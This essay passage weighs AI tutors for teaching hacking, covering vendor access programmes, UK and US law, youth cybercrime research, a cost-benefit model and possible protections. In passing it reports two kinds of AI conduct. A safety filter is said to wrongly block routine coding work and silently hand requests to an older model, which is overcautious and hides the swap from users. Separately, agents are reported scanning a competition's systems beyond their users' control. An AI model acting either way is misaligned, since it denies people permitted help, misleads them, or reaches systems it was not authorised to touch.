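Learners on a commercial platform are clearly its customers. The platform can offer them a tutor built on a standard model with the usual filters. Anthropic requires the platform to tell learners that they are talking to an AI.

Anthropic lets approved organisations use relaxed safeguards in some services for customers. In a managed service, the organisation's own staff use Claude and give the customer only finished work. In a "constrained" product, customers use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. A tutor fits neither category, because the learner has to ask questions and read the replies. Anthropic calls this kind of product "unconstrained" and doesn't yet accept applications for one.

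OpenAI sends companies with customer-facing products to a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners. All are consultancies or security and technology companies, and none is mainly a training platform. Access to the underlying models stays with the partner. This arrangement suits a consultancy, whose staff can review each finding before a client sees it, but it would be hard to reconcile with a tutor that thousands of learners question directly. OpenAI hasn't ruled out such a tutor, so a training platform could still apply.

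Filters can make a standard tutor less predictable. Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back* complains that Anthropic's tighter filter wrongly blocks more requests for routine coding and debugging, and silently passes blocked requests to an older model. If that happened in a tutor, a learner could get an expert explanation of one error and a much weaker explanation of the next without knowing why. Immersive sells cyber training, so it has an interest in looser restrictions, but Anthropic itself had warned that a larger safety margin would block more harmless requests.

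Platforms can avoid some of these problems by asking learners to bring their own AI, as Hack The Box does. Each learner then uses the model under their own account, and the platform doesn't need approval to supply it. An experienced tester whose employer has Red Team Access might be able to use it for practice, if the company regards training as authorised internal work. A beginner on a free account gets the standard filters and must pay for a subscription before applying to have them relaxed.

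## Do the benefits of teaching hacking with AI outweigh the risks?

The benefits of a tutor that helps beginners with practice exercises probably outweigh the risks, although that judgement depends on several quantities nobody has measured. An AI agent that carries out the attack itself is harder to justify. Teachers were arguing about whether to teach hacking at all long before AI tutors existed.

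### The older argument about hacking courses

In 2003, the University of Calgary prepared to open registration for a course on writing viruses and worms. The plan set off a fierce dispute among security professionals (Gaudin, *College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate*, 2003).

Critics of such courses have made two different complaints. *Why we should not teach hacking to IT bachelor students* (2023), from Kristiania, a Norwegian university, argues that undergraduates may lack the basic knowledge and maturity for the subject. If so, universities could teach it later. Pike (2013) reports a more serious worry, that learning offensive skills draws students towards crime, which would be a reason not to teach hacking at any stage.

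According to Pike, supporters reply that ethics training runs through the related courses and prepares students to make good choices. But a hacking lecturer writing in Times Higher Education says ethics isn't on the syllabus and that students get only a legal caution, mainly to protect the university from liability. By contrast, the University of Maryland's *When Is Hacking Ethical?* (2022) describes a course that tells undergraduates to leave some of what they practise in the classroom.

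*Teaching Offensive Lab Skills* is unusual in using evidence about what students did afterwards. It uses student surveys and logs of malicious activity, and finds a potentially high risk that students will use their new skills illegally. It still recommends offensive exercises, as long as teachers also teach ethics with them. The logs are a good reason to take the risk seriously, but records of students who took a course can't show what they would have done without it.

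### How young people get into cybercrime

*Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (National Crime Agency, 2022) does not list hacking courses among the routes young offenders take into crime. We would expect a police study to include them if they were a major route. The most common first step is online gaming. An opponent uses a paid service to flood a young player's connection with traffic and knock them offline. The player finds out how it worked, then tries it on somebody else. Many learn to use these services from online videos before they visit a hacking forum.

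An earlier study by the agency had similar findings. BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* reports that many offenders started on websites about cheating in or modifying games, and that the average age of those interviewed and arrested was 17. The study included only a small number of interviews.

Both studies came out before ChatGPT and describe people the authorities already knew about. The 2022 assessment is also less reassuring about AI than about courses, because it says ready-made tools and step-by-step videos have almost certainly made it easier to start hacking. An AI that explains or operates such tools could plausibly do the same.

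Most young offenders don't go on to more serious cyber offences. Of 67 young people involved in traffic-flooding incidents, eight (12%) did. In a separate sample of 188 people referred for preventive work, the authorities identified nine (5%) who offended again. We can't credit the preventive work with the lower figure, because the two samples measure different things and neither has a comparison group.

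Practising hacking legally may even steer some young people away from crime. Preventive work has included giving them access to the training platform Immersive Labs, and the agency thinks this is likely to stop some of them from offending. In a survey after a similar initiative, a hacking contest in December 2020, most respondents said they understood the Computer Misuse Act better, but the survey didn't check whether they obeyed it.

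### What the law punishes

Some of the gamers in the assessment did not know they were committing a crime. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies only to people who know they lack authorisation, but they don't have to know that what they are doing is illegal. The National Crime Agency warns that even buying things in a game without the account holder's permission breaks the law.

A good motive is no defence to the basic offence of unauthorised access, a position that the CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* criticises. But the maximum sentence rises from two years to five if the person intended to commit or facilitate a further serious offence.

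Liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, also depends on authorisation and intent. Someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it commits an offence, whatever their purpose. Other offences in the Act require an intent to defraud or extort.

Neither Act bans teaching people to hack. A tutor's operator in Britain might worry about the "hacker tools" offence, which covers any program or electronic data and so could include a script the tutor writes. But an operator who intends no harm commits the offence only if they believe the tool is likely to be misused, and the Crown Prosecution Service says suspicion is not enough. When the guidance first appeared, a reader of Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* feared that penetration-testing courses would become illegal. Another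 reader pointed out that prosecutors are told in the guidance that a legitimate industry makes such tools.

Suspecting that a few unknown learners are criminals seems very different from believing that a particular script will probably help one of them, but the Act doesn't define "likely", so this is uncertain. The American Act has no general offence of supplying hacking tools. Its closest equivalent covers trafficking in passwords or similar information with intent to defraud.

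These laws leave teachers free to teach, but they are mostly enforced after someone has done harm and the police have identified them. They also do little to enforce AI companies' own rules. The US Department of Justice won't charge someone with hacking solely for breaking the terms of a publicly available web service. A company that wants to control who gets help therefore has to do most of the enforcement itself.

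### Teaching openly

*The ethical teaching of ethical hacking* argues for open teaching and recommends compulsory security courses with more offensive content. It reports wide agreement in the literature that teaching students to hack benefits society overall, and every ethical hacking expert interviewed for it agreed. The works it cites date from 2005 to 2015, before AI tutors, and experts who hack for a living are likely to favor hacking courses. But the argument for open teaching applies naturally to AI tutors: attack techniques are already public and defenders need to understand them, so restricting the teaching would hurt defenders more than attackers.

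People build hacking tutors because beginners struggle to use techniques that are already public. If a tutor makes those techniques much easier for an honest student to use, it presumably does the same for a dishonest one. The fact that most beginner material is public is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and supporters can't claim a large benefit for learning while assuming there is no uplift for attackers.

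A better argument for AI hacking tutors is that attackers can get similar help from a general chatbot. This may well be right for beginner exercises, but it depends on which other AI models are available, not on whether the knowledge is in a book.

The claim that defenders need these skills has also become more complicated. In 2024, the certification body ISC2 estimated that the world needed 10.2 million security workers and that the shortfall had grown 19% in a year, according to ASIS International. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) surveyed 16,029 people in the field and omitted the estimate, because respondents considered a lack of skills more important than a lack of staff.

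| Reported to ISC2 in 2025 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Critical or significant skills needs | 59% (44% in 2024) |
| The right number of security staff | 34% |
| Freezes on hiring security staff | 39% |
| Cuts to the security budget | 36% |
| Layoffs of security staff | 24% |

A student who learns to hack may therefore struggle to find a job, or may get one that another qualified applicant would have taken. The survey better supports training people who already work in security. But they most often lacked skills in AI (41%) and cloud security (36%). They less often lacked skills in application security (28%), where knowing how attacks work is clearly useful.

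SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports similar findings from a smaller survey. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% said their teams lacked the right skills, and 27% reported breaches that they linked directly to such gaps. SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certifications, so both gain when employers worry about skills.

### Checking users first

OpenAI and Anthropic take the second position, which is to verify people before giving them advanced help. They assume that some help is too dangerous to give everyone, that checks can separate safe users from unsafe ones, and that honest users can pass those checks without too much trouble.

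The first assumption is reasonable for the most capable agents. The second is doubtful, because an identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends to do, and a beginner planning a first crime has a clean record. A professional credential doesn't reveal intent either. Bahn pointed out years ago in *Ethical hacking courses fail to provide practical information to security professionals* that security professionals probably already have the skills to cause havoc at their own organisations.

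Identity checks could still deter people they fail to detect. The National Crime Agency thinks young offenders carry on partly because they believe they are anonymous and too young to interest the police. Sending an AI company a photo of their passport may weaken that belief.

How much the check burdens honest users depends on what it requires, and a strict requirement could exclude most of them. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the British government intended to reform the Computer Misuse Act to give researchers a legal defence for scanning systems on the internet, but only if they were British nationals with a particular professional accreditation. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce, held that accreditation. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said that tying protection to roles or certifications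 would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

Her objection applies equally to AI access that depends on professional credentials. Tompkins and colleagues note that learners from marginalised groups already find it particularly hard to reach a mentor, and these learners may also find it harder to get an institution to vouch for them.

Defenders of verification can reply that beginners don't need advanced help, and that checks needn't require professional credentials. A university could confirm that someone is enrolled on a security course, for example. That would be much fairer to students, but it wouldn't help a talented 15-year-old learning alone, the kind of person the National Crime Agency wants to guide towards legal practice.

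### Explaining attacks without carrying them out

A third approach is to let AI teach concepts freely but restrict it from carrying out attacks. The argument is that most of the educational benefit comes from explanations, while most of the uplift to attackers comes from agents. Anthropic's standard filters come fairly close to this approach, since the company intends them to allow education and block exploit development.

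There is some evidence for both the benefits and the risks. In the trials outside security, students seemed to learn more when AI explained things than when it did the work for them. The agent in RAND's retest solved attack chains that almost nobody in the original trial had finished with a chatbot's help.

But the "onboarding" uplift that Aguirre and colleagues found among novices complicates this position. A tutor that explains concepts gets people started, so an explanation may do more to create a new attacker than a script the person can't use. The participants' chatbots could also write code, so we don't know how much of the early uplift came from explanation alone.

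The limits of explanation are also hard to define, as the filters' overlapping categories show. A developer can set a clearer limit on tools by giving the tutor no way to run commands or connect to other machines. The user could still copy and run the tutor's code, but would have to know how.

Some teachers would reasonably object that students need to practise with agents because they will have to supervise them at work. AI was the most common skills need in ISC2's survey. However, Kearns and colleagues recorded agents scanning for ways into the picoCTF competition's systems, apparently beyond the control of the students who had started them. Students could practise with agents on isolated machines, which would restrict where the agents can attack without banning them from lessons.

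Because open-weight models are only about half a year behind, both this approach and verification mostly delay attackers. Defenders can use the delay to fix weaknesses, but a restriction designed for this year's best agent will do little against next year's freely available ones.

### An example with 100,000 learners

Suppose a tutor has 100,000 learners, of whom 0.1% (100 people) intend harm. Suppose it also raises their chance of carrying out a successful attack by 18 percentage points, borrowing the estimate for novices from RAND's trial. It would then produce 18 more successful attackers. If 90% of them could get equal help elsewhere, the tutor itself adds about two:

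100,000 × 0.001 × 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8

Now suppose the tutor also raises the share of learners who become defenders by 2 percentage points, or 2,000 people. One attacker may do far more harm than one defender prevents. The tutor breaks even when an attacker does about 1,100 times as much harm as a defender prevents (2,000 ÷ 1.8). If each defender prevents $5,000 of damage, the benefit is $10 million, and the extra attackers would each have to cause about $5.6 million of damage to cancel it.

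The break-even point moves a great deal when the inputs change.

| Inputs | Extra attackers | Extra defenders | Break-even ratio of harm to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.8 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| No attacker could get equal help elsewhere | 18 | 2,000 | 110 |
| 1% of learners intend harm | 18 | 2,000 | 110 |
| 90% of the new defenders could also have learned elsewhere | 1.8 | 200 | 110 |
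| 1% intend harm, and 90% of the new defenders could have learned elsewhere | 18 | 200 | 11 |

The fourth row is easy to forget. If general chatbots are good enough to replace the tutor for attackers, they may be good enough to replace it for students too. Anyone who lowers their estimate of the tutor's harm for this reason may also need to lower their estimate of its benefit.

The discount is also larger for one tutor than for all of them together. Suppose ten companies offer equally good tutors, and each reasons that its own adds only two attackers because the other nine exist. Each may be right, but the ten together could be responsible for most of the 18. A company deciding whether to launch can reasonably count two attackers, but a government setting rules for every company should start from 18 and subtract only those who could get the same help from sources that would remain available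 anyway, such as open-weight models.

Harm per attacker is even harder to estimate, because a few attackers do most of the damage. Suppose 99 out of 100 attackers cause $10,000 of damage each and the last causes $50 million. The average is about $510,000, but no attacker causes close to that amount. Two extra attackers would most likely cause $20,000 of damage between them, with about a 2% chance that at least one of them would cause $50 million.

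Real cases vary in this way too. The Crown Prosecution Service describes a teenager, Mudd, who wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others. The program carried out 1.7 million attacks. Total losses don't help much either in estimating the harm one more attacker would do. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations* puts the cost of cyberattacks to Britain at almost £15 billion a year, but we can't calculate the average harm per attacker without knowing how many attackers there were, and an additional novice is unlikely to be an average attacker.

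The example also treats the number of people who intend harm as fixed, although the older debate was about whether that number changes. Suppose the 100 would-be attackers succeed 30% of the time without AI help and 48% of the time with it. Because 90 of them can get equal help elsewhere, about 46 succeed without the tutor and 48 with it. That increase of about two would disappear if the tutor's lessons on the law persuaded four of the 100 to give up, and it would roughly double if the tutor tempted four more people into crime. A tutor's effect on what people want to do could therefore matter more than the skill it gives them.

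Only the 18-point figure came from a study. That estimate was not statistically significant, and it measured chatbots' effect on a practice exercise. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a tutor helps people attack real systems, how many learners intend harm, how many could and would switch to an equally good tool, or how many more people become defenders because of a tutor. Training platforms could study how many become defenders fairly easily by following up with their users. The share who intend harm is much harder to measure because few people would admit it in a survey.

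### What a tutor's operator can do

A tutor's operator can choose among several protections without waiting for these numbers. No trial has measured their effect on misuse of a hacking tutor, so the evidence for them is indirect.

| Protection | Evidence that it helps | Cost to honest learners | How easily an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints only | Limited a loss of learning in a maths trial, no test against misuse | Slower progress, some frustration | Very easily, with a general chatbot |
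| Practice machines only | Follows from the design, no trial | Low for beginners, higher for those who want to use their own agents | Hard within the tutor, easy with another tool |
| Logging | Young offenders' belief in anonymity seems to encourage them | Less privacy, possible embarrassment | Easily, with an open-weight model |
| Identity checks | Similar reasoning to logging | High for children, hobbyists and people without credentials | Easily for beginner help, less easily for the best agents |
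| Teaching law and ethics | Low reoffending after preventive work, but no comparison group | A little time | An attacker can ignore it, but switching tools doesn't undo what they learned |

Confining the tutor to practice machines seems the best value, because it limits misuse at almost no cost to beginners.

Identity checks look like a poor choice for a beginners' tutor. Suppose a check turns away half of the 100 people who intend harm and 10% of honest learners. With the inputs above, it prevents about one successful attack (50 × 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.9) but excludes nearly 10,000 honest people, about 200 of whom would have become defenders because of the tutor. Some of the honest people excluded would find another way to learn, but the loss would still outweigh the benefit of preventing one attack.

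The result could be quite different for a powerful agent. If the agent raised attackers' success rate by 50 percentage points and only half of them could find an equally powerful one elsewhere, the same check would prevent 12 or 13 successful attacks. This supports verifying people who want a powerful agent while leaving the beginners' tutor open.

Teaching the law takes little effort and is clearly needed, because some young offenders don't know they are committing a crime. A warning to stay out of trouble is probably not enough. Before each exercise, a tutor could ask learners who owns the target and what the owner has agreed to, which a professional tester would have to establish. Learners should also hear that the law may not protect well-meant research on systems they don't own. Reform of the Computer Misuse Act is still to come, in a National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp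 Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. The version The Record described would require researchers to stop as soon as they found a weakness, before confirming it was real.

A large platform could test whether such lessons work by giving them to a random half of its new learners and comparing how many in each group try to reach machines outside the exercise. If 1% normally did so and the lessons halved that rate, the platform would need about 4,700 learners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
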